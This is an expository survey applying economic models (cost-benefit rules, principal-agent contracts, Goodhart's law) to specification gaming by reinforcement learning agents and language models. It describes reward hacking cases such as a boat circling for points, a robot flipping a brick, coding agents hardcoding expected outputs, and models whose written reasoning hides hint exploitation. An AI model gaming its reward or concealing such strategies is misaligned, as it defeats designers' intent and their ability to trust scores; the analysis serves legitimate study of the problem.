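# Economic models of specification gaming by reinforcement learning agents

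## Specification gaming seen as a choice between costs and benefits

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the reward or test set for an AI system without achieving the result its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, illustrated the idea with a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. They had by then collected around 60 examples from artificial agents.

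The homework case also suggests an explanation. Copying takes less time than studying, a right answer earns the same mark whether the student copied it or worked it out, and the teacher may never find out. On a cost-benefit account, artificial agents game for similar reasons, because gaming has a greater net benefit for them than doing the intended work.

Many of the well-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Discounting therefore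 makes a quick route to a reward worth more than a slow route to the same reward, which already penalizes effort that takes extra steps.

The grader is whatever computes the score. It may be a suite of tests, a program, a person, or a reward model, which is a second AI system that learns to predict people's judgements. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anything measures it. Designers usually have a reason for using a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing, so researchers commonly reward the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed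 on the early levels and killed monsters.

### The flipped block and the circling boat

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack produced no learning, because random movements almost never produce a stack. They therefore added rewards for intermediate stages. Their final scheme gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for stacking it. While they were designing these rewards, one version measured the lift from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that version measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face and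 is easier than picking the brick up and placing it.

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players score by hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained that they had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

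An economist would distinguish these two cases. The boat gamed its reward because gaming earned more. Flipping the brick earned the same reward as lifting it as intended but took an easier movement, so its advantage was a lower cost. Popov and colleagues also describe an agent that held its brick and would not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In economic terms, the grasping reward it would have given up was the opportunity cost of stacking.

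The costs of gaming depend on the environment as much as on the reward, so nobody could have found the boat's loophole by reading the scoring rule alone. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably would not have learned to circle if the game's designers had spaced the targets a little differently or left out the lagoon.

Not every surprising solution is gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that broke with expert convention and helped it win the game, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Experimenters avoid this problem by building the loophole themselves. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as hacking if it earns the proxy reward while a loophole is open and fails once the loophole is closed. One loophole was a hint that gave away the answer to a mathematics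 problem. When the researchers replaced it with a wrong hint, a model that had learned to copy hints failed. This test classifies results and does not show what, if anything, the model intended.

### The rule

The cost-benefit account comes down to one inequality. An agent games when

(chance gaming succeeds × reward) − cost of gaming − expected fine

is greater than

(chance honest work succeeds × reward) − cost of honest work.

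The expected fine is the probability of an audit multiplied by the size of the penalty. The cost term covers the other things gaming requires of the agent: extra steps, extra tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces one at a time), or departure from its usual behaviour. The risks of failure and penalty are also costs in a broad sense, but they have their own terms in the inequality. A similar rule appeared earlier in the economics of crime, where Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere.

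Suppose success is worth 1. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time and costs 0.2. Gaming succeeds 90% of the time and costs 0.05, but the agent pays a fine of 2 if an audit catches it.

| Option | Expected reward | Cost | Expected fine | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gaming, 10% audit rate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Gaming, 40% audit rate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

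Gaming has a much higher expected return than honest work at the lower audit rate, but a slightly lower one at the higher rate. The two returns are equal at an audit rate of 37.5%, where the expected fine is 0.75.

The example assumes that every audit of a gaming agent detects the gaming, that honest agents are never fined, and that an agent keeps its reward even when caught. It also assumes that the agent knows all its options and what each would cost. A learning agent lacks this knowledge. For a robot arm that has never stacked a brick, stacking is not yet an option with a known cost, however large the reward. A more capable agent may be better both at the intended task and at finding loopholes, so the inequality alone does not determine whether greater capability should lead to more or less gaming.

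### Five predictions

The rule is useful only if some outcomes would contradict it. Each prediction below comes from changing one term, starting from the 10% audit rate unless another is given.

1. Gaming falls as it takes more effort. In the example its cost would have to rise from 0.05 to more than 0.6 before honest work won, so a small obstacle should change nothing for an agent with so wide a margin.

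2. Gaming rises as honest work gets harder. Honest work would beat gaming if it succeeded more than 85% of the time. As the task gets harder and the success rate drops below that level, the agent should switch, although the loophole is no wider than before.

3. Gaming follows what the grader pays for. If the grader accepts gamed answers less than 35% of the time, gaming stops paying. The size of the prize matters too, in a way that a designer might not expect. At the 40% audit rate honest work wins narrowly, but doubling the reward for success to 2 lifts honest work to 0.4 and gaming to 0.95. A bigger prize helps whichever route succeeds more often.

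4. Gaming falls with the expected fine. Only the product counts: a 40% chance of a fine of 2 should deter exactly as much as a 10% chance of a fine of 8.

5. Gaming stays the same when only the wording changes and the stakes do not. No term in the inequality refers to how a task is phrased.

The last of these is the easiest to test badly, because an instruction that forbids cheating may also signal an audit to a language model, which would change the perceived stakes along with the wording. A fair test has to state the stakes explicitly and keep them the same while varying the wording.

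Anyone who adds a new cost to the rule after a prediction fails should be able to measure that cost apart from the gaming it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, if a polite request reduces gaming, one can always say that the agent incurs a private cost by ignoring polite requests, and a rule repaired this way explains nothing because it fits any behaviour. This requirement follows the discipline of Becker, who attributed differences in offending to differences in benefits and costs rather than in basic motivation.

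The rate of gaming should change gradually as the incentives change, rather than jump at the break-even point, because policies are probabilistic and tasks in a batch differ in difficulty. It should change fastest where many tasks are close to break-even.

### Does the agent weigh anything?

"Choice" could mean two things here. On the literal reading, the agent represents gaming and honest work as options, estimates the value of each, and picks the better one. On the as-if reading, its behaviour fits the inequality, whether or not it makes this comparison internally.

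Milton Friedman gave a well-known defence of the as-if reading in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, where he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Leaves grow around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the formulas. These assumptions predict well even though leaves don't seek sunlight and the player doesn't work out formulas. Economists have disputed the essay ever since, but its distinction between predictive success and realistic assumptions is useful for machines, to which people readily attribute motives. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) takes a similar approach when it applies criminology to AI models, using theories of crime as sources of hypotheses, "not as claims that machines are offenders".

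Friedman also cautioned that an as-if theory must specify where it holds. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. He preferred to explain the leaves by saying that they simply grow more thickly where there is more sun, because that explanation belongs to a wider theory. Training may similarly strengthen whatever behavior has earned reward, without the agent weighing costs and benefits. This is the main alternative to the literal reading.

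The agent's design does not quickly settle whether it weighed flipping against stacking. Popov and colleagues used two neural networks. One, usually called the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from a given movement in a given position. Training adjusted the other, the policy, towards movements that the critic rated higher. The critic therefore estimated payoffs, but only during training, and the finished policy turns a position into a movement without it. The movements it rated were joint speeds at each moment, and nothing required it to represent flipping and stacking as two plans to compare.

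A better test of the literal claim that an agent weighs costs and benefits is to stop training, change the payoffs in a way the agent can detect, and see whether its behaviour changes. An agent that weighs its options should adjust as soon as it detects the change, while one that repeats what earned reward before should carry on until further training alters it. If the targets in the lagoon stopped reappearing, for example, a boat acting from habit would keep circling even though it could detect that they were gone. Such persistence would be strong evidence against the literal reading. It would still be compatible with the as-if reading, so long as its defenders claim only that behaviour fits the payoffs an agent has trained under.

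Many anecdotes fit both an agent that weighs costs and benefits and one that acts from habit. Dharna and colleagues report that a developer, Whidden, rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for seeing new screens. The agent stayed in the starting town beside animated water and flowers, whose constant small changes produced rewards that were, in Whidden's words, "much easier to farm than continuing to the next town". When Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore. Its gaming followed what the grader rewarded, as the cost-benefit rule predicts. But the agent presumably learned its new behaviour through further training, and if so, habit explains the change equally well.

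The reasoning a language model writes before it answers does not reliably show whether it weighed costs and benefits. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the models that had learned to exploit loophole hints produced reasoning that hid the strategy, so a model may have weighed costs and benefits even if its written reasoning does not mention them. A model can also cite costs and benefits to justify an answer it reached in some other way.

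The as-if claim can fail in more obvious ways. It would count against the claim if rates of gaming stayed flat when effort, difficulty or fines changed enough to reverse the inequality, or if they varied with the phrasing when the stakes had not changed. Such results would not automatically refute the literal claim, because an agent could weigh its options carefully and still get the audit rate wrong. It would then act sensibly on its own beliefs but depart from the rule as an outside observer computes it. An experimenter testing the literal claim therefore needs to know what the agent believes about the stakes, or at least to have told the agent what they are.

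A credible announcement of audits may be enough to deter specification gaming by an agent that actually weighs its options. The announcement will have no effect if the behaviour is only a habit learned in training, so the designer then has to apply the penalty during training, when it can change the policy.

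## Contract models of effort moving to what is measured

The cost-benefit inequality assumes that an agent either games or works honestly, but much work is less clear-cut. A programmer with a free afternoon can split it between getting tests to pass and making the code readable. If only the tests affect her pay, she will probably spend more of the afternoon on them. Economists study this kind of division with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) sets rewards for another (the agent) whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. The contract bases pay on what the principal can observe. When a designer trains an AI system, the designer is the principal and the reward function serves as the contract.

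*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates a management essay that Kerr first published in 1975. He thought it hardly controversial that most organisms, whether rats, monkeys or people, find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. A manager who accepts this will expect trouble, but she needs a model to work out how far effort will shift and whether a smaller reward would do less harm.

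### One bonus, several tasks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output are available and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They argue that a worker usually has several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and a bonus on one task can pull effort away from the rest.

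One of their examples is a teacher. Suppose she is willing to work 30 hours a week for a flat salary, and finds an hour of test preparation exactly as tiring as an hour of teaching pupils to solve unfamiliar problems. The school can ask for a sensible mixture of the two and get it, because she has no reason to refuse. If the school then adds even a tiny bonus for test scores, test preparation pays slightly more for the same effort, so she will spend all 30 hours on it. A school that needs both kinds of teaching does better with no bonus.

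Most tasks compete less completely than that. Leaving out the worker's dislike of risky pay, which lowers the bonus further, the best bonus on the measured task is

B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit that the bonus attracts to the measured one. If extra effort is worth 1 on either task and s is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If the two tasks help each other, s is negative and the best bonus is more than 1.

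The case for a flat salary depends on the worker doing a reasonable amount of both jobs without a bonus. The brick-stacking robot arm did not meet this condition, because it began with random movements. A language model is closer to the teacher, since it has usually learned much of the work from human text before reinforcement learning begins. A strong reward for one part of the job can then upset a balance between the parts that was already tolerable.

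### How strong the bonus should be

Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) uses a multitask model to describe a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion matters more for gaming, and a short derivation shows how it limits the bonus.

Let the list of numbers a give the agent's effort on each activity. The list f gives the value of each activity to the principal, and g gives its effect on the measure. The principal receives f·a, which is each activity's value times the effort spent on it, added up. The measure reads g·a. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, where |a| is the length of a, treated as an arrow. The agent earns a salary plus a bonus b for each point on the measure, and so maximizes

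b(g·a) − |a|²/2

which gives a = bg. Effort follows the measure, and f has no influence on its direction.

The salary has to be high enough for the agent to accept the job, so the principal ends up bearing the cost of effort. What remains is f·a − |a|²/2. If θ is the angle between f and g, substituting a = bg turns this surplus into

b|f||g|cos θ − b²|g|²/2

which is largest when b = |f|cos θ/|g|. The surplus is then |f|²cos²θ/2. A principal who could observe and pay for each activity directly would get |f|²/2, so the measure secures a fraction cos²θ of what was possible. As the measure points further away from what the principal values, the best bonus shrinks, and at a right angle it is zero.

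Suppose the two activities are honest work and gaming. Each unit of honest work is worth 1 to the principal, and gaming is worth nothing, so the value vector is f = (1, 0). Gaming raises the measure by 2 per unit, compared with 1 for honest work, so the measurement vector is g = (1, 2).

| Bonus | Honest effort | Gaming effort | Score | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
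| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The best bonus is 0.2, and the principal does better with no bonus than with one above 0.4. Even at the best bonus, the agent scores 1.0 for work worth 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is rent, the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds true quality.

True value rises with the bonus in every row. Strong incentives are bad here only because the principal must pay for wasted effort, so the argument against them is weaker when the agent is a machine. A designer pays for computing time but does not have to compensate a program for its effort. If gaming is harmless and computing time is cheap, the designer in this model has little reason to limit the bonus.

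The argument holds again if gaming does damage. When each unit of gaming destroys 0.6 of value, f becomes (1, −0.6), the angle exceeds 90 degrees, and every positive bonus makes the outcome worse. The argument also holds if the agent has a fixed amount of effort and something besides the reward influences how it spends that effort, because a stronger reward then crowds out the other influence. A KL penalty, which deducts more reward the further a trained policy departs from an earlier version of itself, keeps the incentive weak in roughly this sense.

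Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, uses almost the same geometry to model systems of competing people, such as scientists whose careers depend on publication counts. He defines the information in a proxy as the cosine of the angle between proxy and goal. People who care only about the proxy still do some good if the angle is below 90 degrees, but do harm if it is above. In his simulations, the losers of each round risk elimination, the winners' practices spread, and corruption settles at a level that depends on the proxy's information and on how much people care about doing the job well. Corruption therefore need not reach its maximum, although Braganza suspects that the angle drifts towards 90 degrees as systems grow more complex.

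Paying more for the poorly measured part of a job can backfire. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) models managers who divide resources between well-measured and poorly measured uses, and reports that stronger incentives on the poorly measured side increase both gaming and misallocation. As a remedy, it studies choosing a different kind of manager.

### When a scoring rule can induce honest work

Baker's agent always spends some effort on gaming if gaming raises the measure at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an evaluator can get only the kind of effort she wants. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities. The evaluator cannot see the activities, only features such as a test mark and a homework mark. Each feature rises with the effort spent on certain activities, possibly with diminishing returns.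 The evaluator chooses a rule that turns the features into a score.

In their main example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but the teacher can make it the best choice by counting both marks toward the grade. If each counts for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. With constant returns, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If only the test counts, cheating is the best choice because it adds 3 points an hour and studying adds 2.

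Now suppose cheating and copying add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can prevent this, because the teacher sees only the marks, which are at least as good as before.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this reasoning into a general test. For each activity, they compute the least total effort, on any mixture of activities, that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on that activity does. If this minimum is less than 1, a rational agent will never choose the activity under any rule whose score rises with the features. If it is exactly 1, a simple weighted sum of the features can induce the agent to put its whole budget there. The minimum does not depend on the size of the budget or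 on how quickly returns diminish, although the weights needed depend on both. If any increasing rule can induce an activity, some weighted sum can too, so a more elaborate scoring formula has no advantage for inducing an activity.

Suppose the only feature an evaluator observes is the share of tests a coding agent's program passes. Writing the expected outputs into the program passes the same tests as solving the problem and takes less effort, so no bonus or pass mark based on that feature alone will make an honest solution the better choice. The evaluator needs another feature that honest work also raises, such as results on tests the agent has not seen, and gaming both features has to take more effort than solving the problem once. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar case of a restaurant on a review website. The restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better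 food brings in both good reviews and visitors.

They assume that the evaluator knows every activity and how it affects each feature. OpenAI's staff did not know that circling a lagoon was an activity available to their boat, so they could not have run the test. The agent in this model also knows the scoring rule and responds to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes that assumption. Its agents may misunderstand the rule or how one feature affects another, and may aim to pass with reasonably high probability rather than to score as high as possible.

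Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, apply the same framework to language models. A designer can describe what she wants only in broad terms, so the reward implicit in her prompt depends on coarse features of the output. As a result, the model could produce some outputs that no such reward can elicit. More computing time increases the amount of output but does not change the mixtures a reward can elicit. Combining several copies of a model under different prompts sometimes helps. In a toy task, the designer wanted reading lists with a particular balance of topics but could prompt only for broader subjects. Merging the lists from differently prompted copies produced balances that no single prompt could elicit.

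### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A grader with too few features is an example of what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People cannot foresee every situation, and working out terms for those they do foresee takes time and money. Engineers also cannot train an agent on a reward they do not know how to implement, just as courts cannot enforce a term that depends on facts no one can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

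They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's lesson to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a quick arrival but has difficulty rewarding the small courtesies that keep traffic flowing. To get any courtesy, she may have to reward speed less than she could, and sometimes she should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. A different remedy copies the business practice of selling a firm to its manager, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, this would mean adding wider results to the reward, such as advertising revenue and bad publicity, because an offensive tag affects those too.

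Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a human employee faces consequences for gaming that the contract never mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a standard example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before someone puts a vase in its path. The robot loses no reward by knocking the vase over, so it does. A human mover paid per box walks around the vase because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and custom would also read a duty of care into her contract. These consequences enter the cost-benefit inequality as costs of gaming. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to give AI systems some way of consulting norms from outside their reward.

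A worker also has her own interests before anyone offers her a contract. On their account, an AI agent has only the goal its designer set, and the conflict comes from the gap between that goal and what the designer meant. This difference changes what counts as an incentive. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models an AI agent with hidden effort and costly checks, and argues that an incentive is real only if it enters the agent's decisions. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success (p = 0.62). Allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60% to 100%. The study measured success, not gaming, and its size means it could have missed a small effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a language model responds to a promised bonus as an employee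 would. Principal-agent models may also apply between AI agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, recommend them for systems in which one agent delegates work to others.

### What an incomplete reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad outcomes can get if an agent keeps optimizing an incomplete reward. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

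Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but rewards the system only for the first two. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome sets each at 5, for a total of 20. The system instead pushes the two rewarded attributes to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly as the rewarded attributes take resources from the others.

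They prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. The loss may still be modest, as it is here. Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition rules out trades that can continue forever without hurting the person. If giving up one unit of well-being always yields one unit of revenue and she values them equally, the robot can trade indefinitely and leave her no worse off. But if each further loss of well-being hurts her more than the last while scarce resources limit revenue, her loss eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

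The robot in this model neglects what its reward omits but does not cheat, so the model explains clickbait better than it explains a flipped Lego brick. Under the same assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the reward at intervals as she sees attributes decline, or by using a reward that also responds to changes in the rest of the world.

### Wang and Huang's equilibrium

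Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the most ambitious attempt to carry Holmstrom and Milgrom's model over to AI. They claim that reward hacking follows from conditions no alignment researcher should deny, whatever the training method. They state five axioms:

1. Quality has several dimensions, N of them.
2. The evaluation covers only K of those dimensions, and K is smaller than N.
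3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite budget of effort, B.
5. Tools interact. With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools whose interaction adds a quality of its own.

Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality qᵢ, with diminishing returns. The designer values the total w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N, where the w's are her true weights. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a similar total with different, "effective" weights:

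measured dimension: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the evaluation's weight on dimension i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from the designer's aims, so far as the agent has absorbed them. Wang and Huang cite Friedman and claim only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising such an objective. They suggest testing this by checking whether the agent uses tokens consistently under different budgets and prices. If that use is consistent enough, some objective of the right general kind could account for it.

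Their Proposition 1 states that the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured dimension than the designer would want, and that total true quality falls short of the best possible. An unmeasured dimension keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every measured dimension keeps more. Because the budget is fixed, effort shifts away from the unmeasured dimensions.

The smallest example has two dimensions and an effort budget of 1, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. Both true weights are 1, and the evaluation measures only the first dimension, also with weight 1. The effective weights are 1 and 1 − λ. Because quality is the square root of effort, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights.

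| λ | Effort on measured dimension | Effort on unmeasured dimension | Measured quality | Total true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.09 |

At λ = 0.5, effort is split very unevenly, but the designer loses only about 5% of the attainable quality. At λ = 0.9, she loses about 23%, even though the score is higher than at any lower λ.

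The word "inevitable" in the proposition's title needs a condition. If the measured dimension matters so much that the best plan puts all effort there, the agent does the same and there is no distortion. Suppose quality is log(1 + e), the true weights are 10 and 1, and the evaluation gives the first dimension its true weight. At λ = 0.5, the ideal plan and the agent's plan both spend the whole budget on the first dimension, even though all the stated conditions hold. The result is sound when the best plan spends something on every dimension, which is probably the more common case. Wang and Huang also concede that an unmeasured quality can benefit from effort on a measured one, as learning does when a student studies for two marks at once.

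Measuring λ is a harder problem. The proposed method compares an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. An agent that games out of habit would behave the same way in both conditions, so its estimated λ would be near zero, as if it had fully absorbed the designer's aims.

### Errors in the distortion index

The paper's practical tool is a distortion index, Dᵢ, equal to a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. Engineers can often compute how a reward model responds to small changes in an answer, so Wang and Huang propose estimating Dᵢ for each dimension before deployment and monitoring the extreme values. Sycophancy is one of their examples. If human raters struggle to tell correct but unwelcome answers from wrong but pleasant ones, the reward model learns to overweight user satisfaction, which raises the index for satisfaction.

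According to their first corollary, an agent overinvests in a measured dimension whenever D is above 1. This can fail with three dimensions. In a counterexample with the same square roots, budget of 1 and true weights of 1, the effective weights are 5, 1.01 and 0.5. These weights arise at λ = 0.5 if the evaluation gives the first two dimensions weights of 9 and 1.02 and does not measure the third. The second dimension has a D of 1.01, so under the corollary it should receive too much effort. It receives 0.04 of the budget, while its best share is 0.33. An engineer who relied on D would therefore cut the reward for a dimension that already receives too little effort.

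The companion claim, that an index below 1 means underinvestment, fails with only two dimensions. If the evaluation in the earlier example gives the measured dimension a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, that dimension's index at λ = 0.5 is 0.75, but it still gets 69% of the effort. Both claims fail because effort depends on how a dimension's weight compares with the other weights. An index should therefore be compared with a kind of average of all the indices, which is about 2.96 in the three-dimensional case, rather than with 1.

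The corollary also ranks dimensions by effort, with a higher index meaning more effort. Its proof relies on the unstated assumption that the true weights are equal. For example, a trivial measured quality might have a true weight of 0.1 and an evaluation weight of 0.3, while an important unmeasured quality has a true weight of 1. At λ = 0.5 their indices are 2 and 0.5, but their effective weights are 0.2 and 0.5, so the important quality receives about six times as much effort despite its lower index. This does not affect Proposition 1, which compares each unmeasured dimension with its own ideal level.

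### More tools and more capable agents

Wang and Huang expect gaming to get worse as agents gain tools. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and engineers check two dimensions of quality for each tool. Ten tools then create at least 55 dimensions, and the evaluation covers 20 of them, or at most about 36%. With 100 tools, it covers 200 of at least 5,050, or at most about 4%. Coverage keeps falling towards zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, and they doubt that any organization will sustain that.

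One might reply that a single overall judgement of the finished work takes in all the interactions at once. The paper's answer is that a scalar score (a single number) gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1. This conflicts with the paper's own model, in which the evaluation reaches the agent as a single weighted total and each quality in that total attracts effort. A scalar that gave every quality its true weight would produce the ideal allocation, however many qualities there were. The allocation therefore depends on whether the score responds to each quality. A reward model may well ignore most interactions between tools, but that would have to be tested.

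Losses also need not grow as coverage falls. Wang and Huang claim that they do, citing Proposition 1, but that proposition does not compare different levels of coverage. In the square-root example with equal true weights, λ = 0.5 and an evaluation weight of 1 on every measured quality, the loss is 5.7% of attainable quality with ten tools and 1.7% with 100. An evaluation that covers very few qualities has little effect on the agent, which divides most of its effort as the designer would. If the evaluation's total weight instead grows in proportion to the number of qualities, and all of it falls on the few that are measured, the loss rises from about 17% to 62%. This second case is probably closer to a task that gives the same reward for passing however complicated it becomes. Wang and Huang propose to test their claim by giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that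 no grader checks. Such a test would need to control how strongly the reward depends on the qualities that are still measured.

They also claim that wider evaluation and better-absorbed aims are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. They give an intuition for this but no proof, and the claim fails in the example with equal weights when λ is small and the evaluation misses most qualities.

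Their last proposal, which they label a conjecture, is that a threshold of capability separates two regimes. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as given and shifts effort within it. In the Campbell regime, it spends some of its resources making its work harder to evaluate. A weak agent gains more from producing quality, but returns to production diminish, and past a certain budget the agent gains more by using an extra unit of effort to degrade the evaluation. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent might leave its designer worse off.

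The agent's objective does not support the claim that a larger budget would lead it to degrade the evaluation. A dimension has a higher effective weight when it is measured, so an agent that reduced coverage would lower its own total. Degrading the evaluation benefits the agent only if it keeps collecting reward for a quality that the grader can no longer check. That is plausible, since a confused grader may award the marks anyway, but it requires an extra assumption about graders.

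## How a cheap action breaks the link between reward and intent

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with good work in the behaviour they have seen. Suppose that, before any reinforcement learning, a coding agent achieves nothing in 50% of its episodes, passes the tests by doing the work in 45%, and passes them by gaming them in 5%.

| Behaviour | Share of episodes | Proxy reward | True quality | Cost | Reward minus cost |
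|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest work | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gaming | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the average quality is 0.45. Reward and quality both equal 1 in 45% of episodes, so their covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. Dividing by the two standard deviations (0.5 and about 0.497) gives a correlation of 0.90, which would satisfy most designers.

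An optimiser that picks the behaviour with the highest reward minus cost always games the specification. The average reward doubles to 1 and quality falls from 0.45 to 0. The correlation between reward and quality is then undefined, because neither varies any more.

Optimisation would still have led to gaming if the correlation had been higher. For example, if the agent had gamed in only 0.1% of episodes and worked in 49.9%, the correlation would have been 0.998. The correlation depends on how often each behaviour occurs, and optimisation changes those frequencies. Working and gaming earn the same reward here, so optimisation favours whichever costs less, and would favour neither if their costs were equal.

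### A barometer with a button

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) studied its causal version, in which someone acts on a variable that predicts the goal but does not cause it.

His example is a dog deciding whether to wear a coat for a walk. The dog earns 8 for going out uncoated in sunshine, earns 4 for wearing the coat in rain, and loses 8 for either mistake. High air pressure brings sunshine in the next period 90% of the time, and a barometer in the house reads the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather. The dog can wait or press the button, and it loses 1 per period for either.

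Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem ten times each, without letting them see the pressure. All ten agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, pressed the button when the reading was low and then went out without a coat, earning 2.05 on average. All ten trained with A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, waited for a real high reading and earned 4.15. Ashton suspects that DQN's store mixed real high readings with ones forced by the button. He tested only two algorithms, at default settings, on one toy problem.

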